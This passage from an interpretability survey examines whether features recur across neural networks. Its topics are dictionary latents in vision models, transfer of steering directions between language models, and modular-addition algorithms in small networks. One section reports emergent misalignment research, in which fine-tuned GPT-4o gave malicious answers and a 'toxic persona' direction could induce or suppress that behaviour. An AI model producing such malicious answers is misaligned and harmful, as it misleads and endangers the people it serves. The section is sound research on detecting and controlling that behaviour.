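In each setting, Li trained five dictionaries that differed only in their seed, sampled 128 latents from each, and used Hungarian matching to find each latent's partner in the other four. That gave 2,560 pairs per setting, which Li scored on 500 photographs not used in training. A match counts as strong if the cosine is above 0.7 both between the two directions and between the two sets of encoder weights.

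| Model and layer | Latents per dictionary | Latents active per token | Pairs that pass | Strong matches | Share of strong matches that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 304 (12%) | 512 | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,338 | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 1,790 (70%) | 2,016 | 89% |

No weak match passed in any of these settings, so the pass rates mostly depend on how many latents recur at all. But between 11% and 41% of the strong matches also failed. Paulo and Belrose counted shared latents by nearly the same standard, so some of theirs would presumably fail this test too.

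The two DINOv2 rows differ in dictionary size as well as in layer. In a trial setting at layer 11 with 6,144 latents, 41% of pairs passed. Moving to layer 6 lowered the rate to 12%, while halving the dictionary at layer 11 raised it to 70%. The choice of 0.25 as the limit matters less than either change. With limits of 0.1 and 0.5, the rates would be 7.5% and 16.3% in the first row, and 61% and 75% in the last. Only 8%, 33% and 58% of the sampled latents in the three rows passed with their match in all four other dictionaries.

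Li used two controls to test whether unrelated latents could pass by chance. The first matched the same latents into dictionaries whose directions stayed at their random starting values, and none of 3,200 pairs passed in any setting. Because those dictionaries also reconstruct the activations less well, the second control used only the trained dictionaries and paired each latent with another latent's match. None of these 4,608 pairs passed either.

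In another check, which bears directly on the opening example, Li copied each dictionary, kept the directions the same and reassigned the encoder weights to different latents. Each latent then had a partner with exactly the same direction, but the partner was active on the wrong tokens. None of the 640 pairs in any setting passed.

All these pairs come from retrained dictionaries of one vision model, so passing the test is evidence about the feature's occurrence in that model and doesn't show that another network has it. Passing also doesn't show that the two latents should have the same label. Li tried to name the latents after the objects they responded to in the photographs, but more than nine in ten remained unnamed.

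### Predicting the result from one layer

The output test runs the later layers again for every ablation. A cheaper measure, the layer error, compares what the two latents add at the layer itself. On one token the first latent contributes $z\,d$ and its match $z'd'$, where $z$ and $z'$ are their activations. Both directions have length one, and $c$ is the cosine between them, so the squared difference is

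$$\|z'd' - z\,d\|^2 = z^2 + z'^2 - 2c\,zz'$$

Adding this up over all tokens and dividing by $\sum z^2$ gives

$$1 + \frac{\sum z'^2}{\sum z^2} - 2c\,\frac{\sum zz'}{\sum z^2} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here $r = \sqrt{\sum z'^2 / \sum z^2}$ compares how strongly the two latents are active overall, and $\rho = \sum zz' / \sqrt{\sum z^2 \sum z'^2}$ is the cosine between their activations across tokens.

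Suppose two latents are equally strong overall, so $r = 1$, and their directions have $c = 0.98$. If they are active on nearly the same tokens, with $\rho = 0.95$, the layer error is 2 − 2 × 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.138, and the pair passes at the same limit of 0.25. If $\rho$ is only 0.6, the error is 0.824 and the pair fails, although the directions agree just as well. The two coffee latents from the opening example, one active at strength 1 on three words and the other on one word, also fail, with an error of 0.68.

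The formula also shows how lenient the usual cosine threshold is. For given $c$ and $\rho$, the error is smallest when $r = c\rho$, where it equals $1 - (c\rho)^2$. For the error to be below 0.25, $c\rho$ must be at least 0.87. A pair with a direction cosine of 0.7 has an error of at least 0.51, even if both latents are active on exactly the same tokens.

The layer error mispredicted the output test's result for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule based on the cosines between directions and between encoder weights. Li devised the layer rule after seeing the results, but it was again more accurate on a second sample of latents. For DINOv2 at layer 6, the layer rule took about 0.01 seconds per pair, compared with 1.08 for the output test.

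A few pairs agree at the layer but differ at the output. Li found eight pairs on which the two tests had consistently disagreed and scored them on 250 new images. The disagreement clearly persisted for one pair, in the smaller DINOv2 dictionaries. It passed the layer test with an error of 0.178 and failed the output test with an error of 0.451. The two ablations changed the output by about the same amount but in different directions.

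This can happen because later layers change some differences more than others. Suppose one latent contributes (1, 0) and its match contributes (1, 0.4), so the layer error is 0.16. If the later layers leave the first entry unchanged and double the second, the effects are proportional to (1, 0) and (1, 0.8), and the output error is 0.64. Li ruled out the network's final normalisation step and any single image as the cause of the disagreement, but didn't identify what in the later layers caused it. An engineer who checked only the layer error would have accepted this pair, so Li recommends using that error to screen pairs and running the output test where an edit's final effect matters.

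### Putting one latent in place of another

An experimenter can also test a match by substitution, subtracting the first latent's contribution and adding its match's in the same run. If the two have the same effect, the output should hardly change. The later layers aren't linear. If they were, the change would be exactly $\delta_i - \delta_j$, and substitution would be equivalent to the output test. Unlike ablation, substitution leaves a coffee signal in place, so the activations stay closer to those the network normally produces. Li reports that Cao and colleagues used such replacements in 2026 to check matches between different layers of a language model.

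If replacing a latent with its match barely changes the output, that is weak evidence by itself that the two have the same effect, because replacing or deleting a latent with almost no effect also barely changes the output. The change should therefore be much smaller than the change from deleting the latent or from replacing it with a random latent that is active about as often.

A single match may also fail because the other dictionary splits the latent into several. Li allowed for this by building replacements from up to eight latents, and then from a weighted sum of all the latents in the other dictionary. Even the weighted sum, the more permissive test, raised the number of passing pairs only from 304 to 345, from 1,057 to 1,104, and from 1,790 to 1,852. Only 17 of the 3,814 weak matches passed when it was used. Splitting into a few parts therefore doesn't explain most of the latents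 that did not recur. They could still belong to a shared subspace like the one Gerasimov's team found, because two dictionaries can span the same plane even when no fixed weighted sum of one's latents activates like a latent of the other.

### Carrying directions between language models

Substituting activations between networks requires a fitted map. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) replaced a whole layer. They ran text through the early layers of one model, translated the activations with a linear map plus a constant, and ran the result through the later layers of a second model. GPT-2 Small feeding GPT-2 Medium had a prediction loss of 3.08, about the same as GPT-2 Small alone (3.07) and worse than GPT-2 Medium alone (2.77). Gemma 2 2B feeding Gemma 2 9B had a loss of 3.28, well above that of either model alone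 (2.52 and 2.36).

The same maps can transfer a single direction. Chen's team computed a direction for answering in a given language by subtracting one Gemma model's average activations on English from its average activations on that language. They then mapped this direction to the other Gemma model and steered with it. They compared the result with no steering and with steering by the target model's own direction, on 163 prompts that didn't ask for any particular language. The mapped direction worked on average, but for some languages it did as well as the target's own direction, and for others it did almost nothing. Directions for more common languages tended to transfer better. Steering towards general formatting instructions gave weaker results.

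Whole dictionaries transferred less well. A dictionary moved from a small model to a larger one reconstructed the larger model's activations better than a random dictionary, but clearly worse than one trained on the larger model. This is partly because the small model has fewer dimensions, so the transferred dictionary can read and write only in a subspace of that size. It was still a useful starting point for further training, and in one pair of models it reduced the computation needed for high reconstruction quality by 30–50%.

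One latent from GPT-2 Small shows that a match can be correct but incomplete. It switches off a particular attention head by making it attend to the start of the text instead of to earlier words. In GPT-2 Medium, the transferred latent also switched off a head, but it had the opposite effect on another head, which Chen and colleagues couldn't explain. Someone who had tested only the first head would have reported that the latent had the same function in both models.

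Each of these pairs came from one family of models with shared training data. Earlier attempts also mostly stayed within a family. *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023) transferred a steering matrix from GPT-2 Large to other sizes of GPT-2 and to the related GPT-J. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) transferred directions from smaller Llama 3 models to the 8B version, where in most cases they showed trends similar to those of the original directions.

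Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested models from three families, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. They fitted linear maps between the models on neutral text, then used these to transfer directions for truthfulness and positive sentiment. They also distinguished steering with a direction from probing with it, where the probe scores activations by their dot product with the direction. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and property, the direction that detected the property best was not the one that steered best.

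The two uses also need different maps. A steering direction $v$ from A becomes $M_{A \to B}\,v$ in B. A probe has to score B's activations, so the map must first translate those back to A:

$$w \cdot (M_{B \to A}\, h_B) = (M_{B \to A}^\top w) \cdot h_B$$

The carried probe is therefore $M_{B \to A}^\top w$. Sadeghi and Becker compared each carried direction with the target model's own direction. For steering, they chose strengths so that every direction changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount, since otherwise a direction could do better simply because it was applied more strongly.

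Carried probes kept 81–91% of the target probe's advantage over chance. Carried steering directions kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 comparisons, although nine of the 12 were inconclusive by criteria fixed in advance. The two shares also aren't on the same scale, because a probe's accuracy has a ceiling and a steering effect has no obvious one. The result is only suggestive, but it gives the coffee team reason for caution, because a coffee direction carried from one model to another may keep more of its ability to detect coffee than of its steering effect.

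### What the map does by itself

A direction carried from model A to model B may have the expected effect because of the map used to carry it. Suppose B's coffee direction is (1, 0), and a linear map sends A's coffee direction to (1, 0) and A's tennis direction to (0.9, 0.44). Both carried directions will make B write about coffee, because the carried tennis direction has a cosine of 0.9 with B's coffee direction. The experiment then shows almost nothing about A. The team can detect this problem by carrying over tennis, tea and a few random directions with the same map and checking whether they also make B write about coffee.

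A rotation can't push separate directions together like this, because it preserves angles. Murphy and Brostow (2026) used a rotation in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. For each word, they computed the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted a rotation between two language models on 6,000 words and used it to carry over the directions of 300 other words. Steering with these was 92% as effective as steering with directions carried over by an unrestricted linear map. Stretching and skewing therefore contributed little, so the map's flexibility is unlikely to explain the transfer. They also fitted a rotation on wrongly paired words, which is a good control for any effect the fitting procedure produces without a real correspondence.

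The rotations also worked between language and vision. A direction for "elephant" minus "dog", carried from Llama 3.1 8B into a model that takes images as input, made that model describe a photograph of a dog as an elephant. In image classifiers trained without text, carried directions raised the scores of classes that weren't used to fit the rotation.

These results support a claim about how models arrange the effects of words. They are weaker evidence for shared features, because the method computes a direction for any word. The method would give B a "coffee" direction even if B's activations never moved along it on texts about coffee.

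### A shared direction for misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that after GPT-4o was fine-tuned to write insecure code, it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Training on other kinds of bad data also causes it, so researchers asked whether the misaligned models have something in common internally.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested for a shared effect using one dictionary of 2.1 million latents, trained on GPT-4o's activations. They fine-tuned nine versions of GPT-4o on insecure code or on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, then ranked the latents by how much their activity had risen. They steered with the top 1,000 and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. Adding the direction of one of these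 ten, which they labelled "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. They limited the steering strength so that at most 10% of the answers became incoherent.

The experimenters kept latents because they worked, so some success is unsurprising. But the OpenAI team report that a single misaligned version is enough to find the most relevant latents, and that these latents distinguish misaligned versions from ones trained on correct answers. This is good evidence that the versions of GPT-4o share a mechanism.

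All the versions started from the same weights, so by the reasoning about shared ancestry they count as a single training run that produced the direction. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) directly supports inheritance in another model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf extracted a small subspace by comparing the model's activations on the same answer under prompts that described the speaker as reckless or careful. Removing this subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference. In a separate test, adding the subspace to the original model produced misaligned answers, while adding a random vector of equal length did not.

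Versions fine-tuned on different subjects shared a direction with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for the control. Removing the subspace also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, so the subspace may carry much of what the model learns from this kind of training, not only the part that makes the misalignment broad. One person ran the study on one model.

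Other studies give weaker evidence for a kind that language models share in general. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models from four families and found consistent misalignment across seeds in only two. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that superficial properties of the training data, such as response length, strongly affected the results, and found only limited evidence for stable internal signs of the phenomenon. The models without consistent misalignment may still have a toxic-persona direction that this fine-tuning doesn't activate, which researchers could test by steering them directly.

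### From the same effect to the same kind

Different causes can produce the same measured effect, especially if the measure is narrow. Suppose ablating A's latent stops A from writing "espresso", and ablating B's does the same to B. A's latent might stand for coffee and B's for Italian words, but a test that counts mentions of espresso can't tell them apart. The share of answers in French and the share that a judge calls misaligned have the same limitation, since each is a single number. The output test is much harder to pass by accident because it compares many values, which for DINOv2 are 257 vectors of 768 entries for every image.

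The coffee team can apply a similar test to A and B without fitting any map if both models use the same tokenizer. The team ablates each latent in its own model, on the same texts, and records how the log probability of each possible next token changes. These changes replace $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$. The table shows them for three tokens and two possible results in B.

| Next token | Change in A | Change in B, first case | Change in B, second case |
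|---|---|---|---|
| espresso | −2 | −1.6 | −2 |
| tea | +1 | +0.8 | 0 |
| pasta | 0 | 0 | +1 |

In the first case the output error is (0.4² + 0.2²)/(2² + 1²), or 0.04, and the pair passes. In the second case B suppresses "espresso" as much as A does but promotes "pasta" instead of "tea", and the error is 0.4. Among the studies of carried directions, Chen's team came closest to such a comparison. They multiplied each latent's activation by its direct contribution to the score of the next token, then correlated these products between the two models. This avoids running the later layers but misses any effect that passes through them.

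If steering B with a carried coffee direction makes it write about coffee, B's later layers can respond to that direction, but B might never produce it itself. The team should also check that the direction is active in B on texts about coffee, and that ablating it there changes what B writes. Most studies of carried directions add a direction but don't ablate it in the target model, so they don't show whether the target normally uses it.

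Two latents that pass all these tests have the same effect in the texts the team tried. They may still produce it in different ways, as the sorting and counting networks of Sun and Toneva did. In A, the latent might raise the probability of "espresso" directly, while in B it might act through a later latent for hot drinks. The two would then belong to one kind under a causal criterion but not under a circuit criterion. To apply the circuit criterion, the team has to trace which parts of the network affect each latent and which parts it affects, which researchers have done in full only for very small networks.

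## Modular addition as a worked case

The best-studied of these very small networks do clock arithmetic. To add two numbers modulo 12, you add them and keep the remainder after dividing by 12, so 9 + 5 = 2. With a modulus of 113, there are only 12,769 possible pairs of numbers to add, so a researcher can check an account of the network against every possible input, which nobody can do for a concept like coffee.

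Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer Transformer on 30% of these sums. It memorised them early on but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, it became nearly perfect on the rest too. Nanda's team then worked out from its weights and activations how it computes the answers.

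### Addition by rotation

The network places the numbers on circles. Let $P$ be the modulus and let the frequency $k$ be a whole number. The network turns the input $a$ into the coordinates of a point:

$$a \mapsto (\cos w_k a,\; \sin w_k a), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{P}$$

At frequency 1, the numbers go round the circle once in order. At frequency 2, each step covers twice the angle, so they go round twice. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, and a full turn returns to the start, just as taking the remainder does.

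At any one frequency, let $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$ be the angles of the two inputs. The network has coordinates rather than angles, but two trigonometric identities give the coordinates of the sum:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

The last layers use a third identity to score each possible answer $c$, whose angle is $\gamma = w_k c$:

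$$\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\sin\gamma$$

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct answer. The network adds the scores from several frequencies and outputs the answer with the highest total.

For example, 3 + 6 equals 2 with a modulus of 7. At frequency 1, the coordinates of 3 are (−0.90, 0.43) and those of 6 are (0.62, −0.78). The first identity gives (−0.90)(0.62) − (0.43)(−0.78) = −0.22, and the second gives 0.97. These are the coordinates of 2 on the same circle. The scores are as follows.

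| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The second frequency raises the correct answer's lead over the nearest wrong answer from 0.38 to 1.60. With a modulus of 113, the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998 at frequency 1, compared with 1 for the correct answer, so a network needs several frequencies to get a large lead.

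### Which frequencies return

A modulus of 113 allows 56 different frequencies, because frequencies $k$ and $113 - k$ trace the same circle in opposite directions. Nanda's network relied on five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and waves at these frequencies explained 95% of the variance in its output scores. Removing any one of the five from the scores made the network considerably worse, while removing everything except the five lowered its loss by 70%.

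The evidence for the frequency-14 feature is therefore about as strong as it can be for a single occurrence. The feature needs both a cosine and a sine, so it is a plane rather than a single direction. In total, 44 neurons work mainly at this frequency.

Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks from other seeds. All four used the same algorithm, but with different sets of only three or four key frequencies. One network used 17, 32, 42 and 51, and so shared 42 with the main network. That overlap is no evidence that frequency 42 is special, because random choices of five and four frequencies out of 56 would share at least one 32% of the time. Frequency 14 appeared in two of 11 further networks, which had a second layer or a different amount of training data. These networks had 41 key frequencies in total, so any given frequency would appear 0.73 times on average by chance.

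Whether the feature recurs depends on how narrowly the kind is defined. "Numbers on a circle at some frequency", or a Fourier feature, recurs in every network that Nanda's team trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and that learned to generalise. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls this circular structure a robust regularity, citing seven studies. The narrower kind, "numbers on a circle at frequency 14", recurs about as often as chance would predict.

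The symmetry of the task explains why. If $a + b = c$, then $2a + 2b = 2c$, and the same holds for any other multiplier. When the modulus is prime, multiplying every number by the same nonzero amount only relabels the numbers and leaves the addition table correct, and some relabelling turns any nonzero frequency into any other. The network starts with no information about which label stands for which number, so nothing in the task favours frequency 14 over 35. The choice must come from the starting weights and the random sample of training sums.

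Suppose one network has a feature at frequency 14 and another has one at frequency 35. The criteria of sameness give different answers.

| Criterion | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Different | The numbers 1 and 2 are 45 degrees apart on one circle and 112 degrees apart on the other |
| Vehicle | Same shape | Each is a circle in a plane, though the two networks' coordinates are unrelated |
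| Effect | Different | Ablation removes a different wave from the scores |
| Place in the circuit | Same | Both take part in the same three steps |
| Origin | Same only in the weaker sense | The training runs are separate, but both features form as the network moves from memorising to calculating |

The usual matching methods would miss the similarity. Over all 113 numbers, the correlation between cosines at two different frequencies is exactly 0. For two equally strong waves, Li's output error would be 2, twice what it would be if the second ablation did nothing. The two features would match perfectly on both measures after the right relabelling of one network's inputs and outputs, but a researcher who didn't know the algorithm would have little reason to try that.

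### Weak and strong universality

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) asked whether this pattern holds beyond addition. They distinguished strong universality, the claim that all models trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits, from weak universality, the claim that common principles underlie the models but each model implements them in a somewhat arbitrary way.

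Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on groups, which are sets of operations that can be done one after another, such as the 120 ways to reorder five cards. A representation assigns a matrix to each operation so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to doing one operation after the other. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and each frequency is one representation. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks look up the matrices for the two inputs, multiply them, and compare the product with the matrix for each possible answer. Nanda's algorithm would be a special case of this method.

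In the main network for reordering five objects, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. One is a single number that records whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps. The other, the standard representation, uses four-by-four matrices. Removing the standard representation's product from the neurons raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing.

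They then examined networks trained on seven groups with four seeds each, and on this group of 120 elements with 50 seeds. The proposed algorithm fitted all the networks, but the networks differed in which representations they used and how many. They concluded that the evidence supports weak universality and counts against strong universality.

That is a fair reading, but "arbitrary" overstates the variation, because some representations recurred more than others. Across the 50 seeds, the even-odd and standard representations were the most common, and one six-dimensional representation never appeared. Unlike the frequencies for a prime modulus, these representations aren't interchangeable, so training can favour some of them.

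Whether features recur also depends on the network's design. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that learn their own coordinates for each number with networks that receive every number as a separate input. With one hidden layer, the second type learns all the available frequencies. Every such network with a modulus of 113 should then have a frequency-14 feature, and the strong form would hold for features. Adding either a second layer or learned coordinates reduced the frequencies to a handful, and McCracken's team don't know why.

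Other researchers dispute the account of group operations itself. McCracken and colleagues report that Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied networks trained on reordering under the same conditions in 2024 and found circuits based on cosets. A coset is a class of operations that agree in some respect, such as all the reorderings that move the top card to third place. McCracken's team think this refutes the claim that the matrix algorithm is universal.

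Chughtai's ablations showed that the matrix product is present in the neurons and that the output depends on it, but they are much weaker evidence about how the neurons compute it. In the main network, the product accounted for only about 11% of the variance in the neurons for the standard representation, and the rest could be removed without harm. A circuit that sorts reorderings into cosets might produce the same results. If so, the networks would still share a principle, as the weak form requires, but not the one Chughtai and colleagues described.

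### Clock and pizza

Ziqian Zhong and colleagues challenged universality for modular addition alone. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) they called Nanda's algorithm the clock and described a second one, the pizza. The clock multiplies coordinates to move around the edge of the circle. The pizza takes the average of the two points, which lies inside the circle like a topping. In terms of the angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the average is

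$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\cos\alpha + \cos\beta,\; \sin\alpha + \sin\beta\bigr) = \cos\tfrac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\,\Bigl(\cos\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2},\; \sin\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\Bigr)$$

The average lies at half the required angle, or directly opposite, so the network has to double the angle. This takes only an absolute value, which is easier for an ordinary layer of neurons than multiplication. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives the resulting score for an answer with angle $\gamma$ as

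$$\Bigl|\cos\tfrac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\Bigr| \cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma)$$

The pizza algorithm's scores have a factor in front that the clock's lack. For 3 + 6 with a modulus of 7, this factor is 0.22 at frequency 1, because the two points are almost opposite each other and their average is near the centre. For 1 + 1, which has the same answer, it is 1. At frequency 2 the factor for 3 + 6 is 0.90, so a second frequency can compensate for the first. Both algorithms give the right answers, so only the pattern of scores distinguishes them from outside.

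Zhong's team tested how much the scores depend on the distance between $a$ and $b$, and used a second measure based on gradients. They classified Transformers with learned attention as using the clock algorithm, and Transformers with fixed attention that weights both numbers equally as using the pizza algorithm. They also reported that one network can contain both algorithms.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, reply that the two designs learn the same thing. They looked at what each neuron in the first layer receives before it applies its nonlinear function. Earlier work had found that this is close to one wave in $a$ plus one wave in $b$, each with its own shift. If the two shifts are equal to some $\phi$, then

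$$\cos(\alpha + \phi) + \cos(\beta + \phi) = \cos\phi\,(\cos\alpha + \cos\beta) - \sin\phi\,(\sin\alpha + \sin\beta)$$

The clock does not arise whether the shifts match or differ. If they match, every neuron at that frequency depends on two numbers, the coordinates of the pizza's average up to a factor of two, and the inputs together fill a disc. If they differ, the neurons depend on four numbers and the inputs lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

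Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded two networks that Zhong's team had published, one as a clock and one as a pizza. In both, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed a disc. They also trained hundreds of networks with a modulus of 59. In both designs, neurons tended to respond most strongly when $a$ and $b$ were equal, which Zhong's team had treated as the mark of the pizza. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

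This is a strong reply about the first layer's inputs because it rests on tests of the published networks. It conflicts less with Nanda's results than it seems to, because Nanda's team fitted products of waves to the neurons' outputs, after the nonlinear function. A neuron that receives a sum can output something containing a product, just as $(x+y)^2$ contains $2xy$.

The claim of full universality relies on a looser standard for what counts as the same. Networks that receive the two numbers' coordinates side by side, instead of added together, formed a torus. Moisescu-Pareja's team count the torus and the disc as one class because the disc is a linear projection of the torus. But this projection loses information, since 3 + 6 and 6 + 3 are different points on the torus and the same point on the disc. The loss doesn't matter for addition, but it would for subtraction, where the order of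 the numbers changes the answer.

### One abstract algorithm

McCracken's team unify the variants at a higher level. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, a number from 0 to 14 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 4 when divided by 5 must be 14. Each remainder corresponds to a coset, and 14 is the only number in that range that belongs to both cosets.

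A prime modulus has no nontrivial factors, so it has no useful cosets. McCracken and colleagues therefore define approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for some frequency. In the example of 3 + 6, the answers with positive scores are 1, 2 and 3 at frequency 1, and 2, 5 and 6 at frequency 2. Only 2 is in both sets. On their account, all the networks narrow down the answer in this way.

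The theory predicts how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose $m$ frequencies are chosen at random for a modulus $n$. With probability at least $\rho$, the correct answer leads every other by more than a share $\delta$ of the top score if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

With a modulus of 113, four frequencies give at least an even chance of a 10% lead. With a modulus of about a million, 12 are enough. The number of frequencies in trained networks did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken's team replaced neurons with fitted waves in networks of one to four layers, and accuracy usually stayed at 100%. With a modulus of 66, which is composite, the networks tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets. This fits the explanation by symmetry, because relabelling cannot turn every frequency into every other when the modulus is composite.

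McCracken's team compare their abstract algorithm to a search procedure that programmers can write with either a linked list or a queue. The clock and the pizza could likewise be two implementations of one algorithm, in which case both Zhong's team and McCracken's could be right, since they describe different levels. The abstract algorithm does exclude some networks, such as one that had memorised a table of sums. Its extension to other groups is a conjecture based on Stander's results, and McCracken's team haven't tested the groups between the simplest and the most complex.

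### Equivalence by implementations

Researchers in these disputes have no agreed rule for when two accounts describe the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva propose that two explanations are equivalent if the same networks implement both. To allow for degrees of equivalence, they measure the distance between the two sets of implementations, defined as the largest distance from any implementation in either set to its nearest neighbour in the other. For the sets of points {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 5} on a line, this distance is 2, because 5 is 2 away from 3.

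Nobody can list all the implementations, so the algorithm samples them by making altered variants. Each round makes one variant of each network and checks whether it is at least as close to its original as the other network is. If the answer is yes $s$ times in $n$ rounds, the score is

$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

With ten rounds there are 20 comparisons. Ten yeses give a score of 1, 16 give 0.4 and 20 give 0.

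Sun and Toneva prove two bounds on the distance $d$ between explanations. Leaving small error terms aside, they are

$$\frac{d_{\text{repr}}}{L+1} \;\le\; d \;\le\; \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + d_{\text{repr}}$$

Here $d_{\text{repr}}$ is the error that remains after fitting linear maps between the two networks' activations. $L$ limits how much the activations can change when the circuit changes a little, and each $\kappa$ is the greatest distance between two implementations of the same explanation. Very different activations therefore imply different explanations, but similar activations imply similar explanations only if both $\kappa$ are small, meaning the explanations are specific. For a template as broad as McCracken's, $\kappa$ may be so large that the upper bound guarantees almost nothing.

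Besides comparing different networks on one task, Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 predicts the next token with how it names a word's part of speech. The similarity score was 0.48 over all tokens and higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend mostly on grammar. Some similarity is expected when both tasks run on the same network, so the differences between types of token are more informative than the overall score.

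Sun and Toneva didn't try their method on modular addition, but we can work out the likely result. No linear map turns waves at frequency 14 into waves at frequency 35. If the variants keep their original's frequencies, they will almost always be closer to it than a network with other frequencies is, and the score will be near 0. If the researcher also counts relabelled copies as variants, the score should rise. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that the choice of allowed alterations determines the level at which the method compares explanations. The researcher still has to decide how narrowly to define the kind before applying the method.

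### From small networks to language models

Modular addition shows that networks with the same task, data and design can learn different features, even when all of them solve the task almost perfectly. We can't infer from this how often it happens in large language models.

The frequencies vary between models because they are interchangeable, but most properties of text are not. Swapping coffee with tea throughout the training text would change its statistics, so it is useful for every model to represent coffee in particular. Features like this may well recur more reliably than frequencies do. The closest parallel in language models is a loop with no natural starting point, which dictionaries from different seeds may divide at different places.

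The small networks give little support to the idea that differences between seeds disappear with scale because a large model has room for every alternative. Deeper networks learned fewer frequencies than the simplest ones, and Chughtai's Transformers learned fewer representations than the plainer networks despite having more parameters. Nanda and colleagues add that larger models use more circuits for much harder tasks, and that their analysis took a lot of manual work.

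The dispute is a reason for caution about claims that two language models share a mechanism. Researchers could run these networks on every possible input and knew the right answers, yet they still disagreed about whether two of the networks used the same algorithm. *Modular addition without black-boxes* points out that Zhong's team confirmed the doubling of the angle by listing the layer's outputs for all inputs, without explaining how the neurons produce them. Language models have too many possible inputs for even that check.

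## Stating how far a finding extends

Suppose the coffee team examines five language models and finds a coffee feature in every one. A claim that language models have such a feature is an inference from this sample to a larger class, which includes models that nobody has examined. It can be wrong even if the team is right about all five.

### Reference classes

A claim's reference class is the set of networks it covers. One way to define the class is to say which of the architecture, starting weights and training data may vary. Model A belongs to all four classes in the table.

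| Reference class | What varies | What could still explain a shared coffee feature |
|---|---|---|
| Networks with A's design and data | Starting weights | Design, size and data |
| The same, in other sizes | Starting weights and size | Design and data |
| Any architecture trained on A's data | Starting weights, size and architecture | Data |
| Language models in general | Everything | The task of predicting text |

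A claim about how common a feature is makes sense only for a named class of networks, because a feature can be common in one class and rare in another. In modular addition, the frequency-14 feature should occur in every network of the simplest design that McCracken's team studied, but in only about 7% of networks like Nanda's, which each use about four of the 56 frequencies.

Researchers can draw seeds at random, but they have no comparable way to sample architectures or text collections, so they have to use the ones that exist. Trott compares this to cognitive science, which long relied too heavily on English speakers from Western, industrialised countries.

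### What five networks or nine can show

Let $p$ be the share of networks in the class that have the feature. If the team draws $n$ networks at random and independently, all of them have it with probability $p^n$. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability is 5%:

$$p^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 0.05^{1/n}$$

For any lower share, a perfect result would be less than 5% likely.

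| Networks tested, all with the feature | 1 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 29 | 59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on the share | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Five successes out of five are therefore compatible with a class in which almost half the networks lack the feature. A single failure lowers the bound considerably. Eight successes out of nine give a bound of 0.57, hardly higher than the bound for five out of five. Negative findings are limited in the same way. Chughtai's team never saw one of the six-dimensional representations in 50 networks, but up to 5.8% of such networks could still learn it.

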